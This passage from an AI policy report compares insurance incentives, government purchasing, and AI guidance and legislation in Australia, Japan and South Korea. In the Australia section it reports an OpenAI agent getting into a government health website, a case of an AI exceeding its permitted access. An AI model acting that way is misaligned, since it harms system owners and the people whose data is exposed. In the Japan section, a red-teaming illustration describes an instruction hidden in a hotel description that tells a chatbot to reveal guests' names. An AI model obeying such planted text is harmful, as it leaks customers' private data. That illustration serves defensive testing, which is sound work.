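An insurer can ask about a safety practice on its application form, charge more to a company that lacks it, or refuse cover. A company that answers falsely may lose its policy. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer, alleging that the company had wrongly claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The two sides then agreed to cancel the policy.

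An insurer could ask in the same way whether a company follows NIST's AI framework or reports control incidents. A discount might still be too small to change much. Suppose a developer wants \$50 million of cover, has a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, and pays 30% on top for the insurer's costs and profit. Its yearly premium is

$$0.02 \times \$50\text{ million} \times 1.3 = \$1.3\text{ million}.$$

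If following the framework halved the risk and the insurer passed on the whole benefit, the developer would save \$650,000 a year. That would cover a few extra tests but not a \$2 million programme.

The insurer would also have to know that the framework halves the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% in one year's claims, it would need about 2,300 companies that follow the framework and as many that don't. It might find enough banks and hospitals that use AI, but the world has only a few dozen frontier developers at most. To insure those developers, it would have to rely on engineers' judgement, and might reasonably ask for an outside audit first.

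Insurers also worry that a flaw in one AI model could cause many claims at once, whereas a fire usually damages businesses in only one place. If 10,000 companies use the same model and a flaw costs each of them \$1 million, insurers face \$10 billion in claims in the same week. One response is to exclude AI losses from coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

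The existence of an optional exclusion is not evidence of how many policies contain it. The forms and rates that insurers file with state regulators would be better evidence of this than the advertising of companies that sell AI cover, and also better evidence of whether following a named framework lowers the price. A company whose insurance costs less if it tests its model has a reason to test, whereas a company with a blanket exclusion pays for its own accidents whether or not it followed any guidance. It may still be careful, but only because its own money is at risk.

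### Which companies these incentives reach

Anthropic's \$200 million contract was small relative to its revenue. In August 2025 the company put its annual revenue, extrapolated from recent sales, at more than \$5 billion, so the contract would have been less than 4% of revenue even if the Defense Department had spent the whole amount in one year. The designation could cost Anthropic more than the contract, because other companies also have to stop using Claude for the department's work. Still, most of Anthropic's customers were outside defense, which helps to explain how it could afford to refuse.

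A developer with \$20 billion in yearly sales might make 1% of them, or \$200 million, to the government. If half of that is profit, the government's business is worth \$100 million a year. The developer would run a \$3 million test to keep it, but would rather lose the customer than accept a delay that cost \$150 million. The government can therefore use purchasing to get a large developer to adopt cheap practices, but probably not to pause.

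By contrast, a small contractor that sells only to federal agencies could go out of business if it lost GSA's approval. Such contractors will take the clause most seriously, although they usually build on someone else's model.

American purchasing rules have little effect on a developer like Z.ai, which had revenue of \$105 million in 2025 and can release a model worldwide without any American government customer. A developer that gives away its weights may have no contract with the people who use them that a buyer could cancel. Insurance can influence such a developer only if it wants cover, or if an investor or business partner insists on it.

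Even a developer that sells to the government can limit the effect of the government's terms by making a special version of its model, as Anthropic did for the Defense Department. It can then follow the terms for that version and change nothing for everyone else. A government that also wants to protect the public has to ask for something the developer cannot do for one customer alone, such as testing the underlying model before making any special version of it.

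## Guidance and legislation in Australia, Japan and South Korea

A government can also set rules for companies that don't sell to it. Australia, Japan and South Korea all started with voluntary guidance on AI. South Korea now has a binding act with small fines, but has not begun to impose them. Japan has an act with no fines. Australia planned binding rules, dropped them in December 2025, and in November 2026 announced different ones for frontier developers.

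### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard on 5 September 2024. It recommends ten practices, called "guardrails", for any organisation that builds or uses AI, though the first version was mostly for those that use it. The employer in the table is an invented example.

| Guardrail | What an employer might do with software that ranks job applicants |
| --- | --- |
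| 1. Accountability | Name a manager who answers for the software |
| 2. Risk management | List the ways it could treat applicants unfairly |
| 3. Data quality and security | Check where the training data came from and who can see applicants' files |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Try it on old applications, then keep checking its rankings |
| 5. Human control | Let a recruiter overrule it |
| 6. Informing users | Tell applicants that software ranks them |
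| 7. Ways to challenge a decision | Give rejected applicants someone to complain to |
| 8. Openness between suppliers and customers | Get the test results from the software company |
| 9. Records | Keep files that an outsider could use to check the other practices |
| 10. Consulting the people affected | Ask disabled applicants what problems they expect |

The *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, told businesses that if they complied with it, they would "also comply with international laws". This is an overstatement, because the EU AI Act, for example, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and none of the standard's guardrails does.

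The government also proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for the most capable general-purpose models. The first nine were almost the same as those in the voluntary standard. The tenth would have required a conformity assessment, a formal check that the company met the other nine. Consultation lasted four weeks and closed on 4 October 2024 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024).

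The voluntary standard was partly a preview of this law. In *Why we wrote the standard*, the department said that it "sets expectations for what future legislation may look like". This gives companies a reason to act early. Suppose the employer can adopt the guardrails now for \$100,000, or wait and pay \$180,000 to redo its hiring process if a law arrives. If $p$ is the probability of a law, and the employer cares only about these costs, adopting early is cheaper when

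$$180{,}000\,p > 100{,}000,$$

which means a probability above about 56%. If the government drops its plan and the probability falls to 10%, waiting costs only \$18,000 on average. Dropping a mandatory plan can therefore weaken the voluntary standard too, even if nobody changes a word of it.

### Six practices instead of a new law

On 21 October 2025 the Australian Government replaced the guardrails with simpler advice. Its *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) has six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan accordingly, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The National AI Centre's longer version, also titled *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), explains how to carry them out.

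The government said in *Supporting safer AI adoption* that industry had asked for clearer, simpler and more actionable advice. The new guidance also covers developers more fully. But it no longer has separate headings for challenging a decision and keeping records for outsiders, each of which previously had its own guardrail. A manager who reads only the short list could miss them.

Simplicity may help with adoption, which was poor. The law firm Maddocks cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had been able to implement responsible practices. These figures are self-reported and do not measure how many organisations used the government's standard, but they suggest that persuading companies of the principles was not the main problem.

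Six weeks later, on 2 December, the government published its National AI Plan. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* explains that the plan ruled out a standalone AI act and the mandatory guardrails. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* argued that Australia already had strong laws on consumer protection, privacy, online safety and other subjects, most of which apply whatever technology a company uses. It also argued that existing regulators know their industries and could respond to specific harms as they appeared. The government also wanted people and businesses to adopt AI, and promised to intervene if more regulation proved necessary.

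Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that the pause gave business what it wanted. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released*, called it a "major reversal", though they thought avoiding big legal changes made sense given the plan's main goal. Greens senator David Shoebridge dismissed the government's "glib assurances" about existing laws, according to Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*.

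The government's argument is reasonable for the hiring software, because an applicant rejected for her age can use discrimination law whether a person or a program made the decision. The argument is much weaker for a frontier model that could help someone make a weapon. Ordinary laws mostly deal with that harm after it happens, and the plan gave no regulator the job of checking a developer's tests beforehand.

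### A safety institute and a second reversal

The plan relied on an Australian AI Safety Institute, funded with A\$30 million, to address new dangers. Ayres and Charlton said in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that it would evaluate emerging capabilities, share information and support timely action. The institute also advises existing regulators, but they keep the power to act.

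The institute started slowly. *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the institute was still recruiting staff and the government had scrapped a separate proposal for an expert advisory body. The paper described the official plan as not much more than a single dot point. In late July, Fraser (2026) reported that the institute had recently got a general manager. Australia therefore went more than half a year without the law it had dropped and without much of the institute that was supposed to make up for it.

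Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed direction on 15 July. In *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026), he promised a set of Australian Standards for AI that would be "Clear, consistent and mandatory", with legislation to reach Parliament early in 2027. He argued that Australia could set terms because AI companies need land and energy, but only if it did so before they had built their data centres. Kimberlee Weatherall, who had criticised the December plan, was not surprised by the shift. She told Information Age that "merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot" (*Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*).

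At that point the standards were mostly about data centres and copyright. *AI in Australia's interests*, a press release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, listed duties to pay for new power supplies and save water, and left AI consumer safety for a later announcement. The data centre rules did not require companies to test their models.

Then the government learned that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website, including a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI had taken 84 days to tell it. On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for frontier developers, as reported in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Under the proposal, described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to:

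- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish a safety and security framework;
- adapt when the standards change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the safety institute would supply technical expertise. The government has not published a bill, a start date, the size of the penalties or the threshold at which a company counts as a frontier developer.

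The new plan covers only developers of the most advanced models, whereas the 2024 plan would have covered ordinary companies with high-risk uses, such as the employer. The new scope suits the incident better, because Australian companies that use AI could not have stopped an agent in OpenAI's own tests, however careful they were.

The government's review of the breach made 18 recommendations, including one to explore protections for companies that report incidents and near-misses. A parliamentary committee later proposed that evaluators with "employee-like access" work inside developers, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), published on 2 December. Developers that train models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of safety bodies. Regulators could not penalise a company on the basis of certain mandatory reports, but could still investigate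 independently. This would give developers some of the protection that the American incident practices lack, without letting them escape a penalty simply by reporting first. Like the government's plan, these measures are only proposals.

### Japan's guides and an act without fines

Japan's AI Safety Institute wrote practical guides before the country had an AI act. It published the first editions in September 2024 and revised them in March 2025.

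The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) sets out what companies should evaluate, who should do it and when. Its subjects include toxic answers, false information, unfairness, privacy, security and whether people can understand how a system works. It covers a wider range than the international network's document on automated tests and is useful to many companies that will never train a frontier model.

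The other guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, divides red teaming into three stages. A travel company with a customer service chatbot might go through them like this:

1. **Planning and preparation.** The company picks a team, decides that leaking customers' bookings would be the worst failure, and sets up a copy of the chatbot.
2. **Planning and conducting attacks.** The team hides an instruction in a hotel description that the chatbot will read, telling it to reveal other guests' names.
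3. **Reporting and improvement.** The team records which attacks worked, and managers decide what to fix and by when.

For the 2025 edition, the institute tried the method on a real system that looks up documents before it answers, according to its page *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド*. It published a detailed account of the steps and examples of the documents a team should produce. This probably helps beginners more than another list of principles would, because a small company can copy the example documents and change the details.

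Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect by that September. The act is mainly meant to encourage AI research and use. The government draws up guidelines in line with international norms, and companies have to cooperate with government measures. If AI harms people's rights, officials can study the case and give the company guidance or advice. The act has no fines, but other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply.

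Advice can probably work in Japan, where ministries have long used informal "administrative guidance". Companies often follow it because they will need the same ministry's goodwill later. Officials have less influence over a foreign developer that sells a chatbot online and needs no licence from them. The act also lets the government learn about problems before it writes detailed rules. Its weakness is that a company that finds a recommended test too expensive can decline to run it and, under the act, face only more advice.

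It is hard to say how many companies use the guides, because there appears to be no public count and companies rarely publish their red-teaming reports. The institute's own trial shows that a team can follow the method, but it isn't evidence that companies do. A survey could ask companies which tests they ran before their last release and whether they changed anything as a result, since asking only whether they know the guides would greatly overstate use.

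### South Korea's binding act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act both promotes and regulates the AI industry. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) says the regulation covers AI that generates content, "high-impact" AI and "high-performance" AI.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to tell people when they use generative AI. The Act defines high-impact AI by its use, for example in medicine, hiring or lending. A company that offers it needs plans for managing risks and protecting users, a way for people to intervene, and records of what it did. It must also "make efforts" to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before building the AI into a product, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

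The draft decree that fills in the act's details set the threshold for high-performance AI at $10^{26}$ computing operations in training, the same as California's and ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Companies with a system above the threshold must manage risks throughout its life and report to the government on what they have done. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry finalised the decree largely as drafted.

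South Korea may have been the first country to pass these duties for frontier AI at national level. Officials called them a world first, which is hard to accept because the EU's duties for the largest models began to apply in August 2025.

The act also gives the Korean AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, a legal basis. Its work includes analysing risks, developing ways to evaluate models and helping companies meet their safety duties. The science ministry enforces the act, so the institute can focus on technical work. Araujo and colleagues recommended this division of work, and Australia now proposes it.

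Unlike Australia and Japan, South Korea uses its guidance to explain duties that companies already have. The ministry published five guidelines with the decree, according to Chambers and Partners' *Recent regulatory trends in AI industry*. They cover transparency, safety, how to tell whether a system is high-impact, what the provider of a high-impact system must do, and impact assessments. A company can ignore a guideline without breaking the law, but it has to meet the duty another way.

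### Small fines and a grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about \$20,000 (Park, 2026), which makes $F$ tiny in the condition $C < R + F + D$. Even a certain fine would not persuade a company to run a \$3 million test. The EU's maximum for developers of general-purpose models is at least €15 million.

The ministry is not yet imposing even these fines. In December 2025, after a public consultation, it refused to suspend the duties themselves, but it is allowing a grace period of at least a year, until January 2027 or later, for investigations and fines. It also set up a support desk for companies, according to Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*.

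IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government has neutralised its own law by delaying the consequences and limiting its reach. It quotes the ministry's stated aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". An Amazon Web Services executive quoted by 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, was more favourable. He said that obligations work best when standards and guidance already exist, and that a first year of guidance was "the right order". His company sells AI services and benefits from light enforcement, but he has a point about small companies, which may not know whether their product is high-impact. Large developers need a year of practice much less, since they already write similar documents for Europe and California.

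The grace period will be more useful if the ministry uses it to settle unclear cases. Six months after the law took effect, companies were still complaining that it was hard to tell which systems are high-impact, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Under amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026, public bodies are to give AI products priority when they consider what to buy. This seems intended to increase AI use, though the government could also use it to favour suppliers with good risk assessments.

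Legislators already want to change the act further. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents can do. Others would loosen the rules, for instance by exempting simple photo editing from the duty to label AI content.

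### One risk assessment in three countries

In all three countries, someone should assess the risks of the hiring software and a new frontier model before release, but the legal position in early December 2026 differs by country.

| Country | Who should assess the risks | Document | If nobody does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, now | Organisations that develop or use AI, including the employer | Guidance for AI Adoption | Nothing under the guidance, though other laws apply if the software discriminates |
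| Australia, proposed | Frontier developers only | AI Standards, with no bill yet | "Significant penalties" of unknown size |
| Japan | Developers and providers of AI systems | The safety institute's guides | Officials may give advice if people are harmed |
| South Korea, hiring software | The company that offers the software | AI Basic Act, decree and guidelines | The ministry can order a correction, but fines are on hold |
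| South Korea, frontier model | The company responsible for a model above $10^{26}$ operations | AI Basic Act, decree and guidelines | The same |

Only South Korea makes risk management a legal duty for both, and no company in any of the three countries currently faces a fine under AI-specific rules for skipping the assessment. After the Korean grace period ends, the ministry could fine the company only if it disobeyed an order to correct the violation. The order may matter more than the fine, because the company could lose far more than \$20,000 if it had to stop selling the hiring software for a month. But the fine would be very small for a large developer that ignored the order.

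The Korean duty on impact assessments is also weaker than it appears. A company can say that it made an effort after doing little work, much as it could with voluntary guidance. The duty to have a risk management plan is stronger, because an official can ask to see the plan.

### What the three cases can establish

These cases show the choices open to a government, but they provide almost no evidence yet about which makes AI safer. The Korean act has been in force for less than a year, without fines, and the new Australian rules do not exist yet. The governments also chose for reasons that could affect the results. For example, if Japanese companies turn out to be careful, they may have been careful already, which could also be why the government thought it could do without fines.

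Australia, Japan and South Korea have too few frontier model developers to compare. None of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 is from these countries. Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, only Naver and Samsung are, both Korean. Naver published its safety framework in mid-2024, about a year and a half before the Korean act took effect, so the act's penalties cannot explain it. Foreign developers already assess their models under European and Californian rules, so if they sell the same models in South Korea, those assessments cannot be attributed to the Korean act.

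Ordinary AI products would allow a better comparison. Suppose 30% of companies that sell hiring software in both Japan and South Korea assess risks before release today. Two years after Korean fines begin, the share is 55% in South Korea and 40% in Japan. If the two countries would otherwise have changed at the same rate, the effect of the fines is

$$(55 - 30) - (40 - 30) = 15 \text{ percentage points}.$$

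Researchers would need to ask companies in both countries the same questions before the fines start, which could be as early as 22 January 2027. They could use Australia's survey of responsible practices as a model, and preferably check the companies' documents too, since some of the 29% who said they had implemented the practices may have overstated what they had done.
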